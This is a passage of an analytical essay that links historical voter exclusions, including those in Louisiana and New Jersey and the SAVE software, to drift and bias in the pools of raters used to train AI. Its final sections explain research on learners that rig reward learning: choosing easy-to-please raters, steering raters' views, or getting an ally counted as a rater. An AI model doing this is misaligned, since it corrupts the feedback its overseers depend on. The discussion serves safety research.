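With $\beta=4$, members need to be a fifth of the population. A small group could close the council because this angered only those who had hoped to join it, but the group had to grow before closing trade, which would anger many more people. In the decade after 1323, the nobles did reserve for themselves the right to bid for the state galleys, which carried the most valuable goods.

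Revolts in 1300 and 1310 failed. Puga and Trefler see them as reactions to the closure of the council, though some historians attribute them to personal motives or family rivalries. After the closure, families dropped out of the council at about a ninth of the earlier rate.

### New Jersey in 1807

New Jersey's constitution of 1776 gave the vote to "all inhabitants" of full age who had lived in their county for a year and owned property worth £50. It mentioned neither sex nor race, so some women and free Black residents voted. Most of the women were single or widowed, because a wife's property generally belonged to her husband. Election laws of the 1790s referred to a voter as "he or she".

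In 1807 the legislature restricted the vote to free white men who were citizens. The Act's preamble cited doubts and differing local practices over whether foreigners, women and Black people could vote. Supporters also complained of fraud. Earlier that year, a vote on where to build a courthouse had drawn far more ballots than the county had eligible voters, and people told stories of men who put on women's clothes to vote again. Fraud had occurred, but white men had taken part in it and kept their votes. The same Act made voting easier for them by treating any taxpayer as if he owned £50.

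Party interest probably mattered too. The Act's sponsor, John Condict, had nearly lost his seat ten years earlier when women voted for his opponent. The legislature left the words "all inhabitants" in the constitution and declared what they meant. Black men in New Jersey regained the vote in 1870 through an amendment to the federal constitution. The state's male voters rejected women's suffrage in a 1915 referendum, and women regained the vote in 1920 through another federal amendment.

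### Louisiana's tests

After 1870 the federal constitution prohibited states from denying anyone the vote because of race, so southern states that wanted to exclude Black voters needed rules that did not mention race. Louisiana's constitution of 1898 required applicants either to prove they could read and write by filling in a registration form without help, or to own property worth $300. It exempted men who had been entitled to vote at the start of 1867, along with their sons and grandsons, if they registered within a few months. Hardly any Black men in Louisiana could vote before 1867. Ernest Kruttschnitt, who presided over the convention that wrote the constitution, told delegates that the plan let white men vote and stopped Black men from voting, and that this was what they had come to do.

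The number of Black voters on the roll fell from about 130,000 in 1897 to 5,320 in 1900 and 1,342 in 1904. White registration also fell, from about 164,000 to 125,000 by 1900. Illiteracy cannot account for the difference, because roughly four in ten of the state's 147,000 Black men of voting age, more than 50,000 people, could read and write in the 1900 census. Poverty and fear kept some of them away, but registrars also had a good deal of freedom in how they applied the test.

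For example, the form asked for the applicant's age in years, months and days. A registrar could help a white man calculate it and reject a Black man whose answer was off by a day. Suppose a form has ten blanks, and every applicant has a 10 percent chance of making a mistake in each. About 35 percent of applicants will fill it in perfectly, and 93 percent will make no more than two mistakes. If a registrar demands perfection from one group and overlooks up to two mistakes from the other, the groups' acceptance rates will differ by 58 percentage points, even though both are equally good at filling in forms.

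In 1915 the US Supreme Court ruled against exemptions based on who could vote before the Civil War amendments. Louisiana's next constitution, in 1921, gave registrars even more discretion by letting them ask an applicant to give a "reasonable interpretation" of any section of the state or federal constitution. The registrar chose the section and judged the answer. Evidence in a later federal case showed that one registrar had accepted "FRDUM FOOF SPETGH" from a white applicant as an interpretation of the right to free speech. Registrars failed Black applicants who were much better educated than the registrars themselves.

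Voters could also remove one another. Louisiana law allowed two registered voters to challenge a third, who then needed three other registered voters to vouch for them. In 1956, members of the segregationist Citizens' Council in Monroe used this procedure against most of the Black voters on the roll. The registrar refused to hear witnesses who were under challenge themselves, so each challenge also removed a possible witness for someone else.

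The Supreme Court struck down the interpretation test in *Louisiana v. United States* (1965) because it left a citizen's vote to a registrar's "passing whim or impulse". The state had by then introduced a more objective test, but the Court upheld an order blocking it in 21 parishes (counties) until everyone there had registered again. White voters already on the roll had never taken the new test, so applying it only to newcomers would have preserved the effects of the old one. A developer who repairs a biased filter but keeps the raters it selected would preserve the filter's effects in the same way.

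### Software that looks for noncitizens

American election officials now use software to find people who should not be on the roll. The main tool is SAVE, a data system the federal government created 40 years ago to check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) describes how the Department of Homeland Security connected SAVE to Social Security records in 2025 and encouraged states to upload their entire voter rolls. By September 2026, SAVE had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens.

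In Texas, the SAVE system flagged 2,724 of 18 million voters. Officials gave them 30 days to prove their citizenship before cancelling their registrations, but immediately reinstated anyone who proved it later, according to NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025). An investigation by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune found at least 87 wrongly flagged voters in 29 counties. All three people flagged in Duval County were citizens. The system often misses that an immigrant later became a citizen, and the department has had to correct data it sent to at least five states.

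*After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (News From The States, 2026) covers an examination that found 22 percent of the people flagged nationwide were citizens. If that rate held for all 28,635, the system wrongly flagged about 6,300 people. That is roughly one in 10,000 of the voters it checked but more than one in five of those it flagged, so supporters and critics can quote very different error rates for the same results. The Washington Times (2026) reported that SAVE's official accuracy figure had fallen from 99 to 98 percent and that the department had lowered its target from 99 to 97, but these numbers measure how often employees got the right answer in manual checks.

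The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how many noncitizens there are to find. Let $\pi$ be the share of noncitizens on the roll, $d$ the chance that the system flags a noncitizen and $f$ the chance that it flags a citizen. Then

$$\text{share of flags that are wrong} = \frac{f(1-\pi)}{f(1-\pi)+d\,\pi}$$

If a roll of a million people includes 300 noncitizens, a system that finds all of them and wrongly flags one citizen in 10,000 will flag about 400 people, of whom 100 are citizens. If officials remove the 300, and 50 more noncitizens register by mistake before the next check, the same system will flag about 150 people, two-thirds of them citizens. The proportion of citizens rises because there are fewer noncitizens to find, even though the system's error rate is the same.

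Before the 2024 election, Alabama officials tried a cruder method, matching the voter roll against a list of people to whom the federal government had once issued noncitizen identification numbers. They made 3,251 registrations inactive. According to *The SAVE tool, explained*, a guide by the advocacy group Protect Democracy, they later acknowledged that at least 2,074 of those registrants, or 64 percent, were eligible. OPB (2025) reported that a judge ordered the state to stop.

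The federal government argues that losing SAVE would make ineligible voters harder to detect, which would undermine elections and public confidence in them. Some ineligible people have been registered. In a letter quoted by The Texas Tribune (2026), Texas's secretary of state wrote that clerical errors had put some people on the roll by mistake, but also acknowledged that other flagged voters had produced proof of citizenship and that some driving-licence records were wrong. In Florida, officials investigated more than 835 people and called 198 of them likely noncitizens, but PolitiFact could not get the officials to disclose how many citizens SAVE had flagged.

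A federal judge blocked the expanded system in June 2026 for violating privacy law, and the Supreme Court revived it in September while the case continued. The majority reasoned that states may still investigate individual voters in the last 90 days before an election, when federal law prohibits systematic removals. Three justices dissented, arguing that the majority had ignored the possible harm to recently naturalised citizens.

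*Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* (Nissenbaum, 2026) reported on a study that nevertheless found SAVE valuable as an initial screen. Using it that way is reasonable if somebody investigates each flag before acting on it. But if officials cancel a registration because nobody answered a letter, they are in effect treating the flag as proof. The numbers are still very far from Louisiana's. Five weeks before the 2026 midterm elections, *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (News From The States, 2026) reported that the search had not led to enough removals to meaningfully affect the elections.

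### The fear of being next

Theramenes told the council that its members could be next, which should have given them a reason to protect him. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008), in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, work out when that kind of fear prevents expulsions. In their model, members who together hold more than half of a group's power can permanently expel the rest. The remaining members divide the benefits in proportion to their power, so everyone wants to be in a small final group. Members can't make binding promises, so those who cooperate in one expulsion may turn on each other afterwards.

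A group is stable if no part of it could expel the rest and then be stable itself. Suppose members have almost equal power, with tiny differences that break ties:

1. One person is stable.
2. Two people are not, because the slightly stronger one expels the other.
3. Three people are. Any two could expel the third, but the weaker of the two would then be expelled in turn and so refuses to take part.
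4. Four people are not, because three of them can expel the fourth and then be safe from one another.

Suppose five members have powers of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02, 1.03 and 1.04, for a total of 5.10. Four of them could expel the fifth, but a group of four is not stable, so one of the four would soon be expelled too. A group of three is stable, and the three weakest members hold 3.03, or 59 percent of the power, so they expel the two strongest. Each of the three prefers this trio to any other because weaker partners leave more for each of them, which makes being slightly stronger a disadvantage here.

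Six members also shrink to three, since some trio holds just over half the power. Seven is the next stable number. Three members out of seven are too few to win, and any four, five or six who won would later shrink to three. At least one person whose help they needed would be expelled later, and that person refuses. In general, if $k$ is a stable size, the next one is $2k+1$, which gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. (With exactly equal power, two people would be deadlocked and therefore safe, which would upset the sequence. The model excludes this by assuming that no two different coalitions have exactly the same power.)

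Requiring more votes for expulsion can make members less safe. Suppose expelling someone takes more than 60 percent of the power, and two of three members can expel the third, but neither can then expel the other. The weaker of the two risks nothing by joining in, so the third member is expelled. Under simple majority rule all three would have stayed, because the weaker partner would have feared being expelled next.

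The model explains Theramenes' advice better than his death. He had told the Thirty that whenever they killed a prominent man, others like him became frightened and turned against the government. The council could follow this reasoning as well as he could, but its votes did not matter once armed men stood at the railing. Fear of being next protects members only if those who feel it have enough power to stop the first expulsion.

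They also have to expect it. In the model, members differ only in power, so a winning group cannot credibly promise to stop removing people. A rule based on sex or race can work like such a promise. White men in New Jersey could support the Act of 1807 without worrying that it would soon apply to them. White Louisianans had less reason to feel safe, and tens of thousands of them disappeared from the roll too. Raters have little protection of this kind, since they usually have no vote on one another's removal.

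### Appeals and the way back

| Case | Who applied the test | Who could hear an appeal | How excluded people returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athens | The Thirty | Nobody, once a name was off the list | The exiles won a battle |
| Venice | The Council of Forty, then the Great Council | The same councils | The nobles made rare exceptions, as in 1381 |
| New Jersey | The legislature, through local officials | In practice, the legislature | Federal amendments |
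| Louisiana | Local registrars | In practice, federal courts, decades later | Court rulings and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 |
| SAVE | Federal software, then local officials | Local officials and the courts | Proof of citizenship |

The four historical exclusions lasted until insiders made an exception or someone outside the electorate intervened, because the people excluded could not vote to end them. A mistaken removal today is easier to reverse, partly because the voter can show documents to an official who did not write the software. Most naturalised citizens are also still on the roll and can vote against politicians who treat them badly. In 1904, Louisiana had 1,342 Black voters, too few to put much pressure on politicians in this way.

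But an appeal of this kind can correct only a mistake in applying the rule. The three voters in Duval County could show that they were citizens, and the rule admits citizens. No proof would have helped a woman turned away in New Jersey in 1808, because the officials had understood the rule correctly. Similarly, a rater whom a filter mistakes for a bot can be reinstated by proving that they are human, but that proof won't help a rater whom the filter discounts for holding an unusual view.

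## Drift when each round of training builds on the last

The Thirty in Athens and the registrars in Louisiana knew whom they wanted to exclude. But a recognised group can also change without anyone intending it or filtering out dissenters, because each round of training starts from the result of the last. Small groups can disappear by chance, and AI judges that replace raters may judge differently. The system can also change its raters' opinions, or a learned rule can be applied to cases unlike the ones it was learned from.

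### Losing a group by chance

Suppose a developer refills all 100 of its rater positions every round, and the chance that a position goes to someone from a given group equals that group's share of positions in the previous round. Something like this could happen if the developer asked randomly chosen raters to recommend their successors, and people recommended others like themselves. Biologists call this process the Wright-Fisher model and use it for genes in small populations, where a rare variant can die out even if it is harmless.

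Let $n$ be the number of places and $p_t$ a minority's share in round $t$. The number of minority raters in the next round, $K$, follows a binomial distribution:

$$K\sim\text{Bin}(n,p_t),\qquad p_{t+1}=\frac{K}{n},\qquad E[p_{t+1}\mid p_t]=p_t$$

The minority's actual share varies by chance, even though its expected share stays constant. With 10 minority raters out of 100, the share typically moves by about 3 percentage points in a round. A group that reaches zero stays there because it has nobody left to recommend anyone, and a group that reaches 100 percent also stays there. The minority eventually reaches one of these two outcomes. If $u$ is the probability that it ends up with every place, its expected final share is $u\times 1+(1-u)\times 0=u$. Because the expected share stays constant, $u$ must equal the starting share of 10 percent, so the minority has a 90 percent chance of disappearing.

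Diversity shrinks at a predictable rate. Let $H_t$ be the chance that two random draws from the pool pick people from different groups, where the same person can come up twice. In the next round, the two draws pick the same place with probability $1/n$, and then they cannot differ. Otherwise they pick two places that the developer filled independently from the last round, so they differ with probability $H_t$. Therefore

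$$E[H_{t+1}]=\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)H_t$$

With 100 places, expected diversity falls by 1 percent a round and halves in 69 rounds.

| Raters in the group, out of 100 | Chance that it is gone after one round | Chance that it vanishes eventually |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 99% |
| 2 | 13% | 98% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.003% | 90% |

This is slow for all but the smallest groups. The group of ten has about a one-in-six chance of vanishing within ten rounds. Chance alone is unlikely to cause much trouble for a developer who retrains a handful of times, unless the pool is small. With 10 places instead of 100, diversity falls by 10 percent a round.

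*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) applies the same mathematics to text that language models repeatedly rewrite, with rare words corresponding to small groups. Riis also covers partial replacement. If the developer refills only 20 of the 100 places and the other 80 keep their proportions, the variance in each round falls to a fifth of what it would be if all 100 were refilled.

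Learned models do not copy their training data exactly, which can make the loss of variety faster or slower. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, trained several kinds of network on their own output. Text-like sequence generators lost variety more slowly than the Wright-Fisher model predicts, because they kept giving some probability to things they had never seen. An image generator lost variety faster, going from thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen rounds. When real images made up about 10 percent of each round's data, all thirty kinds survived.

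Gilestro derives that, under exact copying, if $m$ people join from outside in every round and make up a small part of the pool, the pool settles at about $2m/(2m+1)$ of the outside population's diversity. One newcomer a round preserves two-thirds of that diversity and ten preserve 95 percent, whether the pool has 100 places or 10,000. But this average can be high even when particular groups are missing. A group that makes up 1 percent of the population will appear among ten random newcomers in only about one round in ten.

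Developers can also keep old judgments and add new ones. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) cites findings that models trained on accumulated data avoid collapse, but decline slowly if each round uses only a fixed-size sample of that data. Keeping old judgments protects a group that has left the pool, but it also preserves opinions the group may no longer hold.

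### AI judges in place of raters

AI feedback has the same weakness, because a model trained on past raters keeps rating roughly as they did, even if people now want something else. It may also have matched some of those raters better than others from the start.

A model's verdicts can agree closely with people's on average. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, had six people check a model's verdicts on 90 cases. The model agreed with them 86.7 percent of the time, and they agreed with one another 88.9 percent of the time. With a clear rubric, such a model may be nearly as good a judge as another person. But an average over six people cannot show whether it stands in equally well for different groups.

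Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested this with 23 open models. Each model rated how offensive, polite or intimate a text was on a five-point scale, and the researchers compared its spread of probabilities with the spread of answers from each group of human raters. The models came closest to White and college-educated raters, and matched men and women equally well. Among models trained to follow instructions, the average gap in fit between White and Black raters equaled moving about a fifth of the model's probability by one step on the scale.

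Asking instruction-trained models to answer as a member of the group, an obvious remedy, made them match Black raters less well, especially on offensiveness. The models exaggerated how much Black raters and women differed from the average rater. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters scored texts as 0.052 more offensive than the average rater did, but telling a model to answer as a Black person raised its scores by 0.080. Women's scores hardly differed from the average, but telling a model to answer as a woman raised its scores by 0.039.

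Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found a different lean in seven open reward models. Elle used them to score every possible answer to 493 American survey questions and compared the results with the opinions of 60 demographic groups. The models' scores most closely matched the opinions of people from the American South with less formal education. This need not contradict Occhipinti and colleagues, because they tested different models, and judging the tone of a text is different from choosing an answer about politics. A developer therefore cannot know which way a judge leans without measuring it. The seven models ranked the groups in similar orders, with an average correlation of 0.67, so replacing one with another may not remove the lean. Elle found no evidence that prompting removed it either.

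Evidence from outside the United States is even less reassuring. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) compared five AI judges' ratings of AI-generated stories with ratings by members of five African communities. The judges' scores correlated strongly with those of the Luo raters, at 0.82 to 0.89, but the correlations with the AmaXhosa raters' scores were between 0.26 and 0.40, and none of these was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

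In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) divided raters into four cultural blocs by how traditional or secular their countries are and how much those countries value self-expression over economic and physical security. In most of the datasets they analysed, about 10 percent of items would probably seem unsafe to exactly one bloc. For instance, all five raters from one bloc found an angry comment about the Catholic Church harmful, but none of the eight from another did. On the one dataset that covered all four blocs, four small models did not consistently predict each bloc's verdict better than a rule of calling everything unsafe, though larger models may do better. A small model was fairly good at flagging items on which the blocs disagree, so developers could use it to decide which items most need human raters.

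A lean of this kind can grow if each AI judge learns from feedback that the last one helped to produce. Let $a$ be the share of feedback that comes from the judge, $h$ the share of people who currently prefer gentle answers, $x_t$ the share of round $t$'s feedback that favours them, and $b$ the amount by which each new judge overstates the preference it learned from. Then

$$x_{t+1}=a(x_t+b)+(1-a)h$$

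The feedback settles at $h+\frac{ab}{1-a}$, and the distance from that point shrinks by a factor of $a$ in every round.

| Share of feedback from AI | Rounds to halve the gap after people change their minds | Final error if each judge overstates by 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 point |
| 80% | 3 | 4 points |
| 90% | 7 | 9 points |
| 98% | 34 | 49 points |

Without human feedback, the judge would never adjust when people changed their minds. Gilestro cites documented cases in which synthetic material made up more than 98 percent of the data for aligning leading models, though this includes prompts and answers that models wrote as well as their judgments. The last column assumes that every judge errs in the same direction. Random errors would mostly cancel out, but the similar rankings that Elle found suggest that real errors might not.

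### When the system changes its raters

Raters who stay in the pool can also come to judge differently. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested whether a rater's judgment depends on how capable the rater thinks the system is. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a car that never slips and much worse for one that sometimes does, so two raters who want the same thing can prefer different routes.

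In the experiment, one group of participants first watched a video of a simulated self-driving car that obeyed the law and overtook safely. A second group watched the car drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. All participants then compared 15 pairs of clips. The car drove legally in both clips of each pair, but quickly in one and more cautiously in the other. After attention checks and some balancing of group sizes, the analysis covered 46 people in each group and included only the answers they were extremely confident about.

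People who had seen the crash preferred caution more than people who had seen the good driving ($p=0.015$), but the effect was small. In randomly drawn pairs with one person from each group, the person who had seen the crash had the stronger preference for caution more often than the other person did, by 31 percentage points. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video, so the experiment can't show which video caused the difference. It also took place in one session, so it didn't test whether such effects last.

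A change in raters' beliefs about a system can improve its training. Dandekar and colleagues simulated a system crossing a grid with cliffs and trained it on feedback from artificial raters who assumed it had different levels of skill. When the system moved at random half the time, it averaged −7.4 if raters knew this and −8.5 if they assumed perfect control. When it had perfect control, it averaged 7.9 if raters assumed so and 3.5 if they expected random moves half the time. The researchers suggest showing raters the current system from time to time so that their beliefs stay accurate as it learns. This is sensible, but it also lets each version of the system affect the judgments that train the next.

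A chatbot probably influences raters more when they have no settled opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues review decades of research in which people formed preferences on the spot from whatever seemed relevant. People choose differently when told of a 90 percent survival rate than when told of a 10 percent death rate. They may also pick one option over another and then give the rejected one a higher score. A rater with no view on how a chatbot should break bad news may take the chatbot's usual manner as normal.

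Even a weak pull on raters' preferences can add up. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer blunt answers, and training exaggerates this, as it did for Ada and Ben, so the system is blunt 69 percent of the time. Suppose also that after each round, the share of raters who prefer blunt answers moves a tenth of the way towards the system's behaviour. That share would reach 72 percent after ten rounds and 86 percent after twenty. If it started at 40 percent, it would fall to 28 and then 14. The figure of a tenth is invented, and nobody has measured the lasting pull on real raters. The pull in this example is accidental, whereas a system that moved its raters' opinions to earn more reward would be steering them.

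### Old concepts and new cases

Isaac Asimov's story "...That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974) is about a recognition rule that its designers failed to control. Robots in the story must protect humans and obey their orders. This works in space, where they meet mostly scientists and engineers, but on Earth a robot would also have to obey children, fools and criminals. The manufacturer therefore builds a series of robots called George that are meant to learn whose orders deserve obedience.

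Two of the robots, George Nine and George Ten, help the company with a plan to get people used to robots, and the company then switches them off and stores them. In the brief moments when they have enough power to talk, they work out what makes someone fit to be obeyed. They decide that an educated, principled and rational person should come before an ignorant, immoral and irrational one, and that superficial physical features such as skin colour should not matter. They judge that they are better educated and more rational than almost anyone and that they differ from people only physically, so they conclude that they are the human beings whose orders count most.

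Each of these steps follows from criteria that many people would accept. But two different rules fit everything the robots had learned. One gives priority to rational, principled people, and the other to rational, principled beings of any kind. The rules give different answers only when a robot is a candidate, so no number of further examples in which every candidate is a person would distinguish them.

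A learned rule for picking competent raters could go wrong in the same way. Suppose it learned from human raters alone that good raters know the subject and answer similar questions similarly. Ghafouri and colleagues found that human raters often contradict themselves. A language model could easily be more consistent, so the rule would rank the model above nearly every person. That might be right for questions of fact. But if raters are supposed to represent the public, the rule would replace the people whose views it was meant to find.

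Less exotic concepts change meaning between places. For *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) asked 60 people in 12 countries whether an AI system had shown certain kinds of behaviour in short invented dialogues. One dialogue concerned usog, a Filipino folk explanation of illness. The AI system rejected usog as a medical cause but agreed to help record a visit alongside the symptoms, and raters had to decide whether this encouraged a delusion. The 12 national majorities all agreed on only one of 11 such questions, and on four they gave entirely opposite answers. With five raters per country, one person could often swing a majority, so the true disagreement may be smaller. The best AI judge matched the majorities moderately well, scoring 0.63 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

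*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models' judgments of what is reasonable, a standard courts use, with those of different groups of people. Differences on single questions were often small, but over 25 questions the models were detectably closer to some groups than others. A judge who used one group's idea of "reasonable" or "delusional" for everybody would be applying the concept beyond the cases that shaped it.

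Models may increasingly be involved in decisions about such concepts. In *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Campbell (2026) reported the company's September figures on how much of its research and development Claude leads. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* measures Claude's progress by the stages employees go through, from carrying out specified tasks to designing an approach and finally choosing which problems to work on. The 26 percent figure does not measure how much of the work concerns raters. But an engineer who asks a model to "remove low-quality feedback" lets it decide what counts as low quality, and that model may be an earlier version of the one trained on the result.

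### Telling moral learning from drift

Not every change in a recognition rule is damage. If Switzerland had permanently fixed its electorate after the 1959 referendum, women there would still have no federal vote. People who think it was moral progress when women gained that vote in 1971 need a way to tell progress from mere change. They cannot just apply the standards of 1971, because those standards are part of what changed.

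Raters' approval after the drift is almost worthless as a test. Once the ten minority raters are gone from the pool of 100, none of the remaining raters belong to the group that lost out. After twenty rounds of influence, 86 percent of raters like the blunt answers, up from 60 percent at the start. The Georges, too, are fully satisfied with their own conclusion.

Requiring approval beforehand is too strict, since it would have blocked the Swiss reform for as long as most men opposed it. A better test is whether the *reasons* for a change would have counted under the old standard, even if most people had not yet drawn the conclusion. Condorcet's case for women who owned property passes because it used a premise that defenders of property qualifications already held. Random loss fails because it involves no reasons. But the Georges' argument does rather well, so a chain of acceptable steps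 can still end somewhere its authors would have rejected.

Repeating the process with separate pools can help to rule out chance. If 100 pools each started with a 10 percent minority, then by chance alone about 90 would eventually lose that minority and about 10 would contain only that minority. Learning ought to be more consistent, so chance would be a poor explanation if independently recruited pools all moved to the same view. A shared bias would still explain the agreement well, as the seven reward models with similar leanings illustrate.

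Ghafouri and colleagues list four marks of a genuine preference: it is stable over time, it stays the same when the question is reworded, it is linked to what the person does, and it fits their related attitudes. These tests work well for checking whether a rater has a view at all, but not for judging whether a new view is better, because someone changing their mind for good reasons fails the stability test and someone with settled bigoted views can pass all four.

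When raters' beliefs concern facts, a developer can check them against evidence from outside the process, such as by counting how often the car crashes to see whether raters who came to trust it were right. Riis's model generalizes this idea. If text survives only by resembling what is already common, the record becomes shallower with each round, but richer structure can persist if a test of quality or correctness decides what survives. That test stays the same from round to round. If each round's raters also supplied it, the test would reward whatever had become common, and the record would become shallower, as it does without a test. Similarly, in Gilestro's simulations, a population that adopted its own depleted output as its new standard never recovered what it had lost, even when it later received real data.

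Questions of value may have no measurable outcome, such as a crash rate, that shows whether a change was an improvement. Philosophers who believe in moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks would say that improvement means getting closer to those truths, but they still need evidence of having done so. A developer can observe who is still able to object. When Swiss men voted in 1971 to let women vote, they kept their own votes and could have campaigned to reverse the decision. Minority raters who are no longer in the pool have no such chance, and neither do people replaced by an AI judge. Checking who can still object doesn't settle which view is right, since people with bad views can object too, but it does distinguish changes that people could later find to be mistaken from changes that remove the people who would have noticed.

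## Who can steer the choice of raters

The group whose feedback counts can drift without anybody wanting it to, but it can also change because somebody benefits. That could be the company that owns the AI system, raters who coordinate their answers, or in theory the learner itself, if it earns more reward by consulting people who are easy to please.

### A learner that picks its own reward

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn their reward while acting to maximise it. Such a system's actions influence the feedback it gets later, and that feedback determines what will count as success. Within one round of ordinary RLHF, the system cannot affect the judgments because they are collected before training starts.

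Call the full record of the learner's actions and observations a history, $h$. A reward-learning process $\rho$ is a rule that gives each possible reward function $R$ a probability once the history is complete, written $P(R\mid h,\rho)$. The learner chooses a policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$V(\pi)=\sum_h P(h\mid \pi,\xi)\sum_R P(R\mid h,\rho)\,R(h)$$

where $\xi$ stands for its prior beliefs about the environment. A policy can raise this total by doing well on a given reward function. It can also do so by making an easier reward function more likely to apply.

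Their example is a child who can't decide between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor. The child asks one parent, whose answer decides the career. Banking is the easier career, so the child gets a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor". If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", asking the mother is worth 10 and asking the father is worth 1. The child then learns nothing from asking, and chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask.

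This process is riggable. A process is unriggable if, at every stage, the expected reward function

$$\sum_h P(h\mid \pi,\xi)\sum_R P(R\mid h,\rho)\,R$$

is the same for every policy. Armstrong and colleagues also define a stricter property. A process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine the reward and the learner can only discover them. Formally, each possible environment $\mu$ must have its own probabilities for the reward functions, $P(R\mid\eta,\mu)$, such that

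$$P(R\mid h,\rho)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid \eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h,\xi)$$

The history then matters only as evidence about which environment the learner is in.

The child's rule for learning is the same in every row below. Only the child's beliefs about the parents differ.

| What the child believes | Result of asking the mother | Result of asking the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say banker, the father doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |
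| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Even chance of each | Even chance of each | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Even chance of each | Even chance of each | Unriggable but influenceable |

In the last row, the child cannot gain on average by choosing which parent to ask, but the choice can still decide the career. If the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, the child becomes certain of banking if it asks her and of medicine if it asks him. No fact about the parents makes either answer correct.

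So whether a process is riggable depends partly on how much the learner knows about the people it can ask. A system that can predict each rater's answers, as jury learning does, has the knowledge that rigging requires. (In jury learning the developer picks the jury, so the system cannot use it that way.)

An agent can manipulate even an unriggable process. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides which colour it plays, and it gets a reward if that colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards without swapping the colours. Whether or not it swaps, there is a 50 percent chance that it will be rewarded for White's victory, so the process is unriggable. But swapping lets the agent earn its reward by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

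Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse holds in a weaker form. For any unriggable process, some uninfluenceable process on a large enough set of environments gives the same expected reward after every history, and therefore the same best behaviour. This equivalent process can use reward functions that no parent meant. For the last row of the table, the reward is one and a half times the banker function minus half the doctor function if both parents would say "banker", and half the banker function plus half the doctor function if they disagree. A child who hears "banker" from the mother thinks these two cases equally likely, so the expected reward is exactly the banker function.

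A riggable process can make the learner accept a guaranteed loss of reward. Suppose again that the child knows the parents disagree, and that asking the mother now reduces the reward by 1 whichever career follows. The child still asks her, and gets 9 instead of 1. But judged by either the banker function or the doctor function alone, asking the father would have been better by 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never accepts a loss of this kind, and that for every riggable process, some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy accept one.

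The researchers tested these ideas on a grid of 12 squares. Money lay just north of the starting square and a stethoscope just south. The father stood one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Each move reduced the reward by 0.1. The banker function gave 10 for the money, and the doctor function gave 1 for the stethoscope. The standard learner weighted the two functions equally until it asked a parent. A comparison learner used the answer the mother would give, whether or not it visited her, and the researchers treated that answer as correct.

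| What the learner believed | Standard learner, by its own measure | Standard learner, by the mother's answer | Comparison learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say banker, the father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The parents agree, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard learner wasted four moves walking to the mother for an answer it could already predict. In the second, it avoided both parents because any answer would have committed it to medicine, and it took the money while its reward was still half based on banking. A system that chose its own raters this way would never consult a group whose answers it expected to make its task harder. The third row shows a more ordinary failure, in which the learner asked the father because he was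 closer.

The researchers built these toy problems to bring out the behaviour, so the results show what an optimiser would do under such a rule, not how often real systems do it. A chatbot has no comparable choice when developers pick the raters themselves and train it in separate rounds.

Armstrong and colleagues note at the end of their paper that if a learning process consists of "asking a parent", somebody has to define "asking" and "parent". They leave those definitions outside the paper's scope, but for the choice of raters this point matters more than any of their theorems. All the results above assume that the child has two parents and cannot acquire a third.

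Suppose a learned classifier decides who is a parent. In the harmless case, the parents agree and either answer is equally likely, so asking one is worth $0.5\times10+0.5\times1=5.5$ on average. A neighbour would always say banker. If the child can get the classifier to accept the neighbour as a parent, asking the neighbour is worth 10, so the child gains by doing this if it gives up less than 4.5 in the process. The parents' agreement no longer protects the process, because the child can influence who counts as a parent. A loose definition of "asking" would be just as bad, because it might count "You'd want me to be a banker, wouldn't you?" as asking.

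### Choosing raters in order to learn

A learner that chooses its raters can also use the choice to learn faster. Freedman and colleagues simulated a system that makes recommendations to a student who reads three kinds of paper: applications, benchmarks and theory. In one version, these are worth 8, 5 and 1 to the student, but the system never sees the numbers. Each day it either recommends a conference, which supplies a random paper from its mix of the three kinds, or asks one of three professors to compare two kinds. The first professor answers at random, the second does hardly better, and the third is almost never wrong.

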